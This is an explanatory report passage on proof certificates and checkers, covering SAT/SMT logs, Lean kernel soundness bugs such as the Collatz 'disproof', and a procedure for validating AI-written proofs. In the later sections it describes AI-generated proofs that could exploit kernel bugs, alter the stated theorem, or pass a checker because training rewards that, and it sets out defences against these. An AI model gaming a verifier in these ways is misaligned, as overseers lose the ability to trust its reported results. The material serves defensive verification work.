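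Two halves of one result can need certificates of very different sizes. Among any 18 people there are four who all know each other or four who are all strangers, but with 17 people this can fail. A single example with 17 people proves the second claim. The proof of the first in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) needed 85.5 GB of certificates. Solving took 6.5 hours of processor time, and checking the certificates and turning them into a Lean theorem took another 3.3 hours.

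Szeider also timed several checkers on a 58.7 GB certificate for a similar problem:

| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 294 |
| Check the certificate with a standard checker | 11 |
| Check it with cake_lpr, which has a proof of its own correctness | 43 |
| Check it and create a Lean theorem | 54 |

Storage can be a bigger obstacle than time, so Szeider's tool checks each certificate while the solver is still writing it and then discards it. In the largest run, it checked 174 TB of certificates for the theorem that any 30 points, no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. The run split the problem into 312,418 cases, and every certificate passed. On a sample of somewhat easier cases, checking took about a quarter as much processor time as solving. Szeider doesn't claim a finished Lean theorem for this run, because an early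 version of the tool recorded the cases in a form that Lean can't consistently combine.

A log covers only the steps that the checker verifies. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) describes searches that add clauses from outside the solver, for example to exclude a solution already found so that the search continues. The log marks these clauses as "trusted additions", so the checker would not reject the log if one of them were wrong.

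Szeider avoided such additions in a new count of the ways a small number of queens can attack every square of a chessboard. For a 16 by 16 board, the result confirmed an earlier team's count of 371 essentially different placements, while the standard online encyclopedia of number sequences still listed 43.

### Proofs from SMT solvers

An SMT certificate is harder to produce because it also has to justify reasoning about numbers, equality and other subjects. Suppose the premises state that Ana is the night manager, that Ana got a bonus and that the night manager didn't. Clauses alone can't show the contradiction, so the proof needs a step stating that equal things have equal properties, and therefore that Ana got a bonus if and only if the night manager did.

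In the format that Philipp designed for Z3, every step has a justification of a stated type. For linear arithmetic, the justification is a list of multipliers like those for the school trip. A separate type covers rounding to whole numbers. Z3 also rewrites its input before solving, and the certificate has to justify those changes too. Where Z3 can't yet supply a justification, it writes an explicit "hole", and the checker rejects any proof that depends on one.

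Holes have been common in practice. *Lean-SMT* (2025) compared three combinations of solver and checker on 24,817 standard problems:

| Solver and checker | Solved with a proof | Proof accepted | Accepted without holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| cvc5 and Ethos | 21,541 | 21,196 | 18,018 |
| cvc5 and Lean-SMT | 21,595 | 15,271 | 14,099 |
| veriT and SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 | 4,178 |

With Ethos, 84% of cvc5's proofs were accepted and complete. With Lean-SMT, which rebuilds each proof inside Lean, the share was 65%. A builder who checks only whether a proof was accepted would count more than 3,000 Ethos results as proved even though some of their steps had no justification.

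Newer systems do better in program verification, where a tool turns a program into many small questions for a solver. *crush* (2026) settled 709 of 754 such questions when it accepted the solver's answers unchecked and 693 when it had to rebuild each proof in Lean, so requiring proofs lost only 16 answers. *Sundance* (2026) is a solver that always writes a proof, and its developers ran a checker on the proof of every "unsat" it returned in their evaluation. It supports 91–97% of the questions from three verification systems, and the rest still need another solver.

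Philipp's checkers certified all 3,726 questions that arose in verifying 20 programs. Certification took roughly 22 minutes, about as long as the verification itself, which took 23. But three of the programs were Philipp's own checkers, nine were examples from an earlier tutorial of Philipp's, and eight were small tests that an AI agent wrote to explore the verification system's features. The result therefore shows that the format suits the code it was built for, but is little evidence of how it would do on other programs.

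Philipp also found an SMT solver that produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given. A checker has to compare the proof's starting assumptions with the user's original file, because if it takes them from the certificate, it can accept a valid proof of the wrong claim.

### Proving that nothing better exists

Certificates can also show that a solution is the best possible. Suppose a clinic has three doctors and at least one of every two must be on call. Let x, y and z be 1 for a doctor on call and 0 otherwise:

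x + y ≥ 1, y + z ≥ 1, x + z ≥ 1.

Two doctors on call satisfy all three constraints. One isn't enough, because adding the constraints gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 3, and dividing by 2 gives x + y + z ≥ 1.5. The total is a whole number, so it must be at least 2.

Multipliers alone could not prove this because they cannot rule out fractional solutions. Putting each doctor half on call would satisfy every constraint, with a total of 1.5. Certificates for integer programming (optimization with whole-number variables) therefore also record rounding steps and case splits. A split might consider n ≤ 2 and n ≥ 3 separately and give multipliers for each impossible case. VIPR, a format for exact integer programming, records such steps.

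The multipliers have to be exact. If a proof needs 1/3 and the solver returns 0.3333, the variables no longer cancel. McConnell and colleagues point out that well-known optimization programs such as CPLEX calculate with rounded numbers and can return wrong results, so exact certificates take extra work.

VeriPB is a checker for problems whose variables are all 0 or 1, like the on-call rota. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) used it with a solver that satisfies as many optional requirements as possible. For the typical problem, writing the proof added 19% to the solving time, but for a tenth of the problems the solver took more than 4.6 times as long. Checking the proof took much longer, a median of 43 times the solving time. The researchers consider this too slow for practical use, but they had not yet tried to speed it up.

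According to CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, the 2026 competition for such solvers allowed proofs of up to 100 GB and gave the checker five hours of processor time. In Philipp's project, writing proofs increased the running time of clingo, a solver for problems written as logical rules, by only about 16%. Two checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of 15,693 runs. Nearly 3,000 of those runs ended with a claim that a solution was the best possible.

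### Algebraic proofs

Polynomial equations have certificates much like the multipliers for inequalities, except that the multipliers can themselves be polynomials. For example, the equations x = 0 and xy − 1 = 0 can't both hold. Multiply the first by y and subtract the second:

y · x − (xy − 1) = 1.

If both equations held, the left side would be 0, so 0 would equal 1. The checker only has to expand the left side.

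The same method can prove that a circuit computes what it should. A half adder is a small circuit that adds two bits a and b. Its outputs are the carry c and the sum digit s, and its wiring gives two equations:

c − ab = 0 and s − a − b + 2ab = 0.

The circuit is correct if 2c + s = a + b. Taking the first equation twice and the second once gives

2(c − ab) + (s − a − b + 2ab) = 2c + s − a − b,

so the right side is 0, as required. The certificate is the pair of multipliers 2 and 1.

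Pacheck and Pastèque check longer proofs of this kind, in which each line adds earlier polynomials or multiplies one by another. They were designed with circuits for multiplying large numbers in mind. The intermediate polynomials can become huge, so the computation needed to check a proof depends on how its steps are arranged as well as on the size of the circuit.

If a system of polynomial equations has no solution even in complex numbers, multipliers that produce 1 always exist, though they can be extremely large. An equation such as x² + 1 = 0 has complex solutions, so proving that it has no real ones requires a different argument, in this case that the square of a real number is never negative.

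### Bounds from interval arithmetic

Numerical claims often cover infinitely many values. Interval arithmetic can prove some of these claims by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then so does x², and −x lies between −1 and 0.

Suppose the claim is that x² − x + 1 is positive for every x from 0 to 1. Adding the ranges gives a result between 0 and 2, which doesn't rule out 0. The true minimum is 0.75, but the method treats x² and −x as if they could vary independently. Splitting the range in half solves the problem:

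| x | x² | −x | x² − x + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 | −0.5 to 0 | 0.5 to 1.25 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 | −1 to −0.5 | 0.25 to 1.5 |

Both results are positive, which proves the claim. The certificate is the list of pieces, and the checker repeats the calculation for each. On a computer, the checker rounds each lower limit down and each upper limit up, so rounding can widen a range but cannot exclude a value the function takes. Testing a million sample points would not prove the claim, because the function could be negative between those points.

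The method needs one calculation per piece. If each variable is split into ten pieces, one variable takes 10 calculations and six take a million. The method also can't confirm an exact equality or a bound that the function just touches. The function x² − 2x + 1 is 0 at x = 1, so no piece containing 1 has a positive lower limit.

Interval arithmetic also exposes errors that the usual rules for integrals can miss. When the integral of 1/x² from −1 to 1 is split into pieces, at least one piece contains 0. Dividing by a range that contains 0 gives no finite bound, so the calculation visibly fails instead of returning −2, the wrong answer those rules can give.

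### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026, an answer to the Jacobian conjecture turned out to be short enough to check by hand. The conjecture, which goes back to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one point into another. A map's Jacobian determinant, computed from its derivatives, measures how the map stretches volume near each point. If a map has a polynomial inverse, this determinant is a nonzero constant. The conjecture was that the reverse also holds.

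On July 19, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample found with the model Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The certificate adds three points that the map sends to the same place. Substituting them gives:

| Point | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
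| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 12/8 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points at once, so the map has no inverse.

It remains to check the determinant. Writing u for 1 + xy keeps the derivatives short:

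| | Derivative in x | Derivative in y | Derivative in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 3u²yz + y³(6u + 1) | 3u²xz + y(12u² − 3u − 1) | u³ |
| f₂ | 3u(3u − 2)z + 6y²(3u − 1) | 6x²uz + 27u² − 30u + 4 | 3xu² |
| f₃ | 8 − 6u − 3x²z | −3x² | −x³ |

The determinant of this grid is a polynomial in z. Its z² terms reduce to −9x⁴u⁴ + 9x⁴u⁴ and its z terms to −6x²u + 6x²u, so both cancel. The remaining terms add up to −2, so the determinant is −2 at every point, and the conjecture is false.

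An algebra system can expand the determinant in a moment, and a user who distrusts the expansion can check it with the random test for polynomials. The three coordinates have degrees 7, 6 and 4, so the determinant has degree at most 6 + 5 + 3 = 14. If the determinant were not always −2, an exact calculation at a point with coordinates picked at random from a million values would still give −2 with a chance of at most 14 in a million.

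Kevin Buzzard says in Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (2026) that the result had already been checked in Lean by the time he woke up in London the next morning. Nobody had to know how the model found the map or trust the model's reasoning. The check also doesn't depend on what others write about the map. For example, *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) reprints the map correctly but gives the degree of f₃ as 5 instead of 4, an error that doesn't affect the counterexample.

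Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, derived essentially the same map by hand in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) and described another way to see that it has no inverse. The third coordinate, f₃, factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). If the map had a polynomial inverse, substituting it into f₃ would express the single variable z as a product of two non-constant polynomials, which is impossible.

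A certificate doesn't have to explain anything. The mathematician Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one can check the answer but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". An explanation followed within days. Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) describes how the map comes from sweeping out the tangent lines of a curve, and how similar constructions give counterexamples in every higher dimension.

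The conjecture is still open in two dimensions. A counterexample there could have an equally short certificate, but a proof that none exists would have to cover infinitely many maps.

### Certifying a network once for all sums

Each certificate above covers one answer. Mohsenvand's system, Sketchpad, instead has a certificate for the calculator itself, a small neural network that does arithmetic the way children do on paper.

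An ordinary program lays out the numbers on a grid and gives the network three cells at a time. The network returns a digit, a carry and the next operation. The program writes these down and moves to the next cells. The network receives no other input, so the number of possible inputs is limited. For addition, each column holds two digits or blanks and possibly a carry, which makes 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible inputs. All the procedures together, including multiplication, division and square roots, have 2,446.

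Testing the network in every situation takes 3.5 minutes on a laptop, and it handles them all correctly. If every step is right, each one leaves a correct grid for the next, so the result holds for numbers of any length, as Mohsenvand proved in Lean. In a separate test in a web browser, the system answered all 200 problems correctly, though a typical division to ten decimal places took seven seconds.

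The certificate applies only to the tested files and hardware. The network gives every possible output a score, and in the test the correct output led by at least 3.02. The guarantee holds if every score changes by less than half of that, or 1.51. Processing several steps together changed scores by up to 1.09, which is within the limit. But in earlier versions, heavier compression of the network turned some leads of 9.4 into deficits of 8.9. On a new graphics processor, the software by default retests only the 10% of situations with the smallest leads, so a user who wants the full guarantee has to request the full test.

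Neither the program that lays out the numbers nor the code that copies numbers from a problem into a calculation has a formal proof. A copying error can produce a wrong answer with a valid certificate. If 198 is copied as 189, the calculation returns 63, the greatest common divisor of 252 and 189, and the equation 252 − 189 = 63 certifies it. The step from word problems to calculations, where the model makes the most mistakes, has no certificate either.

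Sketchpad also solves algebra problems and checks the results before returning them. It substitutes roots that are fractions or whole numbers back into the equation, which confirms those roots but doesn't show that it found all of them. For expansions, its default check sets x to 1. This catches any single wrong coefficient but misses errors that cancel. For example, (x + 2)² is x² + 4x + 4, but the wrong answer x² + 5x + 3 also equals 9 at x = 1. A stricter setting tests x = −1, 0, 1 and 2, and would reject the wrong answer because the two expressions equal 4 and 3 at x = 0.

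### Answers without certificates

McConnell and colleagues count more than 100 problems with certifying algorithms, but many functions in algebra systems return only a result. A command to simplify a formula usually gives no derivation, and a command to compute a determinant gives only a number.

A builder can sometimes get a certificate by asking for a different output. Instead of the determinant, the tool can return two triangular matrices whose product is the original matrix:

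| Original | | Lower triangle | | Upper triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | = | 1, 0 | × | 2, 1 |
| 4, 5 | | 2, 1 | | 0, 3 |

The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so the determinant here is 1 · 1 · 2 · 3 = 6. The checker only has to multiply the triangular matrices and compare the result with the original matrix. For the large matrices that Mathematica got wrong, this check would involve long exact fractions, but the wrong value could not have passed it.

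A complete factorization such as (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is better evidence than a list of roots. You can check the factorization by multiplying it out, and a product is 0 only if one of its factors is 0, so there are no roots besides 1, 2 and 3.

### Conditions behind the certificate

Many certificates prove an answer only if the input meets some condition. McConnell and colleagues illustrate this with binary search, which looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range left to search. To certify that a number is absent, the program points to two neighbouring entries, one smaller than the number and one larger. This proves the number is absent only if the list is sorted.

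A binary search for 3 in the list 2, 7, 3, 9 compares 3 with 7 and moves left, then compares 3 with 2 and stops. The program reports that 3 is absent and gives the neighbours 2 and 7 as its certificate. The certificate passes, since 2 < 3 < 7, but the answer is wrong because the list isn't sorted. The check proves only that either 3 is absent or the list is out of order.

Many steps in algebra are valid only under certain conditions. For example, when a tool turns ax = a into x = 1, a must not be 0. A certificate for the final answer has to include a proof of each condition, or the reply has to state the condition.

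The formal question must also match the intended one. Szeider warns that a checked certificate can yield a true theorem about the wrong formula. In the main case studies, Szeider therefore used Lean to write the translation into clauses and to prove that the mathematical claim follows if the clauses are unsatisfiable. A faulty translation then makes the proof fail, and a reader has to check only the final statement, such as the one about 18 people. The hexagon run lacked this protection because it reused an earlier project's clauses and relied on that project's translation.

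This method needs a mathematical statement to compare the clauses with. A question about a school trip starts in ordinary language, and if the inequality 48n ≥ 130 leaves out the teachers, a proof about it won't show the omission.

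## Checking the certificate with a program worth trusting

A checker that accepts a bad certificate does the same harm as a solver that returns a false "unsat". Checkers are usually simple programs, but they can still be wrong. In July 2026, Lean's kernel and a second program that serves as an independent check on it both accepted an invalid proof that a famous conjecture is false.

Several things make a checker easier to trust:

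- It is small enough for one person to read in full.
- Its code is public, so outsiders can look for faults.
- It comes with a formal proof that it accepts only valid certificates.
- Other people have written their own versions, and the versions agree.
- It runs apart from the program that produced the certificate, so that program can't interfere with the check.

### How a kernel checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. In the Sunday bonus question, a proof of "if Ana works on Sunday, then Ana gets a bonus" is a function that takes a proof that Ana works on Sunday and returns a proof that she gets a bonus. The kernel confirms that the function's input has the right type, which is called type checking, so it rejects a proof that Ben works on Sunday as input. A long proof requires a huge number of these checks.

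People and AI systems rarely write these objects directly. They write short commands called tactics, which tell Lean to run programs that build the objects. Bugs in those programs are tolerable because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof. Every statement follows from False, so a bug that lets the kernel accept a proof of False lets it accept a proof of any statement.

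### The trusted base of a Lean proof

The kernel is only one of the things that must work for a verified theorem to be right.

| Part of the trusted base | What could go wrong | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | The rules allow a contradiction | Compare the rules with set theory |
| Axioms | The proof assumes something false | List every axiom it uses |
| Kernel | A bug lets an invalid proof through | Run several kernels |
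| Compiler and runtime | A correct kernel becomes a faulty program | Run kernels built with different compilers |
| Hardware and operating system | A memory fault changes the verdict | Repeat the check on another machine |
| Definitions and statement | The theorem isn't the one the user wanted | Have an expert read them |

Werner and Carneiro showed that the rules of Lean's logic are free of contradictions if and only if an extended version of ZFC, the usual set theory used as a foundation for mathematics, is too. The extension assumes that infinitely many sets of a very large kind exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that Lean and this extended set theory can also prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

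The compiler usually matters only because it built the kernel. But a proof can also use native evaluation, where Lean compiles a calculation, runs it and adds the result as an axiom. This is faster than having the kernel do the calculation. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September 2026, reported that the compiled code for a function that cuts up text could disagree with the function's logical definition in Lean, and that this was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms showed that the proof relied on native evaluation.

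Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while a Lean program runs, can also have bugs. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a weekend of tests on lean-zip, a compression program with a formal proof of correctness. A Claude agent ran the program more than 105 million times. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime that affected every version of Lean up to then.

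### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly applying a simple rule to any positive whole number eventually leads to 1. The rule is to halve the number if it is even, and otherwise to triple it and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. As of July 2026, nobody had found a proof or an exception.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean project that appeared to contain a complete proof that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, later described what had gone wrong.

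The bug in Lean's kernel concerned nested inductive types. An inductive type is a kind of data that a user defines by listing the ways to build it. A list of numbers, for example, is either empty or a number followed by another list. A nested type refers to itself inside another type. A family tree, for instance, can be defined as a person and a list of smaller family trees.

To handle a nested type, the kernel builds a simpler helper type. If the surrounding type had a parameter that none of its parts used, that parameter disappeared from the helper type, and the kernel never checked it. The kernel could therefore accept an expression of the wrong type, which made a proof of False possible.

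Nanoda did check that parameter, but the older version had an unrelated bug. It did not verify the name of a structure's type when an expression took one component out of the structure. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and nanoda had a fix a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar's project contained an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the project to a small proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed and improved the fix, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

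Kumar believes the two bugs surfaced so close together by coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner attributes the timing to models having recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

Ordinary users were unlikely to run into the Lean bug, because the part of Lean that processes what people type would have caught the bad expression. The exploit needed a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. But Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking suspicious proofs, gave no protection unless it also ran an up-to-date nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) advises anyone who may receive malicious proofs to update both nanoda and Lean.

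Checking a proof with two kernels protects well against accidental errors, because both kernels would have to fail on the same expression by chance. It protects less well against a proof designed to exploit bugs, because one bug in each kernel is enough if a single expression can trigger both.

### Further searches for kernel bugs

Before the Collatz bug, Patrick Hulin had found another that July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) announced the fix. A malicious program could exploit that earlier bug only by running in the same process as the kernel. The bug did not affect Comparator, because Comparator checks the finished proof separately.

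After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. The search found more programming mistakes. Nanoda caught all of them, and the developers fixed them.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) describes the six fixes that came out of this search. Three fixed soundness bugs, one fixed a possible soundness bug, and two fixed faults with no known effect on soundness. Only one of the six faults could have let a false proof through Comparator, and only if the user hadn't also run an external kernel such as nanoda.

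In March 2026, Stérin had used Claude Opus 4.6 to search several proof checkers for the same kind of fault. The search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda and none in Lean's official kernel. Those results favored Lean's kernel over nanoda, but by August nanoda was catching the official kernel's mistakes. A search that finds no fault shows only that the model used could not find one with that amount of effort.

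The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, lets anyone compare kernels on the same proofs. In late November 2026, its tests included 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel, nanoda, and lean4lean (which is written in Lean) rejected every invalid proof. These scores don't prove the kernels are free of bugs, because the tests include past exploits, such as the one from the Collatz case, that developers have already fixed their kernels to catch.

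Some of the arena's 36 checkers have wrongly accepted invalid proofs, so a builder needs to choose one with care. The entries include one written in COBOL and one in TeX, a typesetting language. In *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn writes that building a checker is "not an afternoon project", but a dedicated amateur can do it. Lean can export a proof in a documented format, so a new checker only has to read this format and check the types.

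### How much a kernel should contain

Lawrence Paulson, the creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the underlying problem is that some kernels contain too much. Lean's kernel includes the rules for inductive types, which is where the Collatz bug was. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) writes that several soundness bugs in Rocq came from pattern matching with recursive functions, which is also part of its kernel.

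Isabelle and the related systems HOL Light and HOL4 start from a few axioms and construct recursive data types and functions from them, using code outside the kernel. This is tedious for the developers, but a mistake in that code can't make the system inconsistent, because the kernel checks each step.

Paulson also considers it unnecessary to store proofs. In the systems he prefers, a theorem is a protected kind of data that only the kernel's rules can create. Other parts of the program can make a theorem only by asking the kernel to apply a rule, so the system can discard the steps of the proof. Lean stores the whole proof so that other programs can check it again, which takes a lot of memory. On July 30, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Nanoda hadn't caught the Collatz error either.

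Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes from the OpenAI search. The AI, not nanoda, had discovered them, because it was already looking for weaknesses in the kernel. But someone who ran both kernels would have been safe from them.

After the Collatz case, some people suggested preventing programs from sending definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's stored files directly or change what is in memory. The kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself, in its own process. Storing the proof makes this possible, because a fresh program can read it after the untrusted code has stopped running.

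The Collatz case supports Paulson's view on kernel size and de Moura's on separate checking, and a system can follow both. Breitner has written a tool that constructs every kind of inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves that the results obey the expected rules. Isabelle does something similar outside its kernel. Lean's developers are also simplifying the logic that a kernel must implement.

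Anyone who puts soundness first can use HOL Light or HOL4, as Paulson recommends, or Candle, a version of HOL Light with a formal proof of its own correctness. But a builder also has to consider that Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians and has a very large library.

Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability. His *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) starts its argument for Lean's reliability with Lean's logic. Hales finds some reassurance in Werner's work, which shows how to translate mathematics from set theory into a type theory like Lean's and back. That work is a reason to trust Lean's logical rules, but the Collatz bug was a mistake in the program that applies them.

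Hales also describes how quickly formal proofs have grown. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture has about 500,000 lines and took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Nobody is likely to read a proof that long, so confidence in the theorem has to come from the rest of the trusted base.

### Kernels with a proof of their own

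Lean now comes with con-leche, a kernel that has a formal proof of its consistency. De Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts can be interpreted as true statements about sets. False has no such interpretation, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it.

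The guarantee rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz case, but it rests on three assumptions:

- The set theory behind the proof is consistent.
- Lean's official kernel was right to accept the proof about con-leche.
- The compiler and runtime turned con-leche's code into a program that behaves as written.

The second assumption is less circular than it may look. A bug in the official kernel would matter here only if the proof about con-leche happened to rely on it, and anyone can check that proof again with another kernel.

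To reduce the risk from the third assumption, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. A formal proof shows that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler or runtime bug in Lean is unlikely to exist in Rust too, so a user who runs both kernels is well protected against such bugs. The two kernels are not otherwise independent, because they share an algorithm.

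A verified checker can be slower than a standard one, as cake_lpr was in Szeider's timings, but the verified checker con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than Lean's official kernel when checking Mathlib, Lean's main library. Con-leche declines some input that it can't handle. In the arena, it rejected 94 of the 97 invalid proofs and declined the other 3. Declining is safe as long as the surrounding software doesn't treat "declined" as "accepted".

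Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is an older attempt at a verified kernel, but its consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types when the Collatz bug appeared. Carneiro had based the code for inductive types on the official kernel, so lean4lean had the same bug. De Moura writes that trying to complete the proof would have exposed the bug.

In October, de Moura expected lean4lean to be fully verified within a few months. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that by early December there were rumors that AI had finished the theoretical part, but it was still unpublished. Until the proof is complete, lean4lean is useful mainly as one more kernel, and it is a weaker second check than nanoda because it closely resembles the official kernel.

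Con-leche had its first famous test in November, when Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians hurried to check it, and con-leche was one of the tools they used.

### A procedure for AI-written proofs

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are built to mislead. It places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. An AI system can produce a misleading proof without bad intentions, because training can reward whatever gets past a checker. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

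The reference describes four checks, each stricter than the last:

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted this proof, with no gaps in the proof itself |
| List of axioms | The results it relies on have no gaps, and nobody has added assumptions |
| lean4checker, which replays the stored proof | No theorem has bypassed the kernel |
| Comparator with several kernels | The statement is unchanged, and a bug must affect every kernel to do harm |

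For an AI-written proof, a builder can combine these checks as follows.

The first step is to write a file that states the theorem but leaves the proof blank, which Lean's developers call the challenge. The statement still needs a separate check that it expresses the original question, but fixing it in advance prevents the AI from proving something easier. This step comes before compiling the AI's files because they could alter the challenge when compiled.

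The second step is to compile the proof in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can read, change or send. Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles, so an AI-written file could in theory delete the user's data.

Compiling is also a test, and Buzzard's Xena post lists whether the code compiles as the second question to ask about a Lean project, after the question about the statement. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard put them in a sandbox, quickly ran out of memory, and would make no claims about the proof until the code compiled. So Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, and the code compiled there.

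**3. List the axioms.** The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, lists everything that the proof assumes, including assumptions in earlier results. Three axioms are standard:

- `propext`: statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can choose an element from any non-empty type.
- `Quot.sound`: when a type is formed by grouping related objects, related objects become equal.

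The name `sorryAx` means the proof, or something it depends on, has a gap. The blue check marks don't rule this out, because they appear even if an earlier theorem is incomplete. A name containing `_native` means the proof uses native evaluation, which other kernels can't confirm because they don't have access to Lean's compiler. Any other name is an extra assumption, and the theorem is only as reliable as that assumption.

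**4. The builder should run current versions of at least two independent kernels.** Since version 4.35, the command `lake check --paranoid` has checked a project with the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and with a version of the official kernel designed to stop if its memory becomes corrupted instead of silently returning a wrong result. The official kernel and nanoda are a good minimum because different people wrote them in different languages, and nanoda is not a copy of the official kernel. If the kernels return different results, the builder should treat the theorem as unproved and report the disagreement to Lean's developers.

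**5. Compare the result with the challenge.** Running more kernels can't reveal that the AI has changed the theorem or one of its definitions. Comparator checks this as well as the proof. Lean's developers created it for competitions in which language models submit proofs. Lean's *Comparator* describes the steps:

- It builds the challenge and the AI's solution in a sandbox and exports both.
- It confirms that the theorem and every definition it uses are the same in both.
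- It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
- It sends the exported solution to the kernel.

The export step matters because Lean normally loads its stored files straight into memory, where a specially made file could do damage. Comparator reads the exported text instead.

In July, Comparator used only Lean's own kernel unless the user switched nanoda on, so a proof that relied on the Collatz bug could pass. The reference now recommends the `--paranoid` setting, which runs several kernels, for proofs that may be malicious. Even then, the result can be trusted only if the sandbox and Comparator work correctly and no bug affects every kernel.

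Comparator can't catch a proof that "the maximum is A" when the proof defines A as "the maximum", so someone has to read every definition that the challenge leaves open. When the question is whether a conjecture is true, the builder can avoid open definitions by posing two challenges, one for the conjecture and one for its negation.

Very large projects are harder to check. One already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura writes that the current way of running external kernels won't work at that size. Lean's developers want a more compact export format and a way to recheck only what has changed. For now, lean4checker can check selected files and assume the rest are correct, which saves time but adds the unchecked files to the trusted base.

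## Using a tool's verdict to train or grade a model

Developers also use symbolic tools to decide which answers a language model should learn from. The model attempts many problems, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. Similar programs mark many of the benchmarks used to compare models. A marking error during training can affect more people than a faulty check on one user's answer, because it can change how the model answers everyone.

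### From verdict to reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model using a tool's verdict on its answers. For questions with a short answer, a program called a grader extracts the final answer from the model's text and compares it with a reference answer. The simplest graders compare the characters, while others use an algebra system such as SymPy to test whether the two expressions are equal. Formal proofs need no reference answer, because a proof checker such as Lean can check them directly.

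Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe how they trained a model to write Lean proofs in this way. In each round, the model wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems, or 8,192 in total. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

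Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 16 of the 32 proofs pass, each gets an advantage of 1. If only one passes, its advantage is about 5.6, so a rare success on a hard problem has a strong effect. If all 32 get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

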